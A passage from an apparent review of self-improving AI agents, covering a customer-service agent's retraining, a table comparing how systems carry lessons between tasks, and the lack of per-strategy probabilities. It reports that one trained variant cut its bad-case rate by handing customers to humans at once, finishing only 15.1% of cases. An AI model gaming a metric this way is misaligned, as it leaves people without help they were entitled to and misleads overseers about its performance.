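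The fall in bad cases to 1.97% (11 of 559) may also be partly luck. In the last round, Jiang and colleagues tried four variants of the training loss, scored all four on these 559 cases and deployed the one with the highest combined score. They also changed the harness between versions, but this affected GPT-5.4 too, so it matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.4 within each period than for the trend across versions.

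Another of their experiments shows that a low bad-case rate can be misleading. They trained V4 on the same corrections with a common method that teaches a model to prefer the corrected reply over the faulty one. The bad-case rate fell from 4.11% to 1.88%, lower than V5's. But the model had learned to pass customers to a human immediately, and it completed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Its combined score was 56.6, so it could not replace V4.

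Jiang and colleagues chose not to use customer satisfaction as the reward because most customers never rate a conversation, ratings arrive only at the end, and scores depend on couriers and food as well as on the agent. Production incidents have similar drawbacks as a reward for coding agents, and the delays are longer. Finding the cause is probably the hardest step to carry over to code, because an inspector can read a whole conversation within a day, while a software fault may involve hundreds of changes. Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurately causes were identified, even for customer service.

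### Whether any system keeps odds for its strategies

The table compares the systems that carry something from one task to the next in production or daily use.

| System | Evidence | What changes | Approval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty | Review comments, a few production errors | Instruction file | Pull request | None |
| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi | Logged failures | Rules and checks | The owner | Replays of five failures |
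| Bernstein | Failed tasks and repeated repairs | Test suite | Automatic by default | None |
| Jackson and colleagues | Users' reactions | Model parameters | Test suites | Random assignment of users |
| Factory | Signs of friction, error logs | The agent's code | One person | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Confirmed bad conversations | Model parameters | Tests, live comparison, one person | GPT-5.4 at the same time |

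None of these systems keeps an explicit probability for each strategy and revises it after a production incident. The survey of 108 methods also had no category for production incidents, though a company may keep such probabilities without publishing them. Cursor's training and *CARE* change how likely a model is to act in a certain way, but that likelihood is spread across the model's parameters. An engineer therefore can't look up the odds for a particular strategy or correct them by hand after an incident.

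The support count that Jayaram and colleagues attach to each guideline comes closest in form to the success and failure counts that a Beta distribution needs, because it belongs to a reusable piece of advice. But it only rises, each time the agent derives the lesson again, and no count records the failures that following the lesson causes. If the agent had recorded how many tasks succeeded and failed under the faulty guideline about pages of results, it could have begun to lower its confidence in the guideline without waiting for a person to find the mistake.
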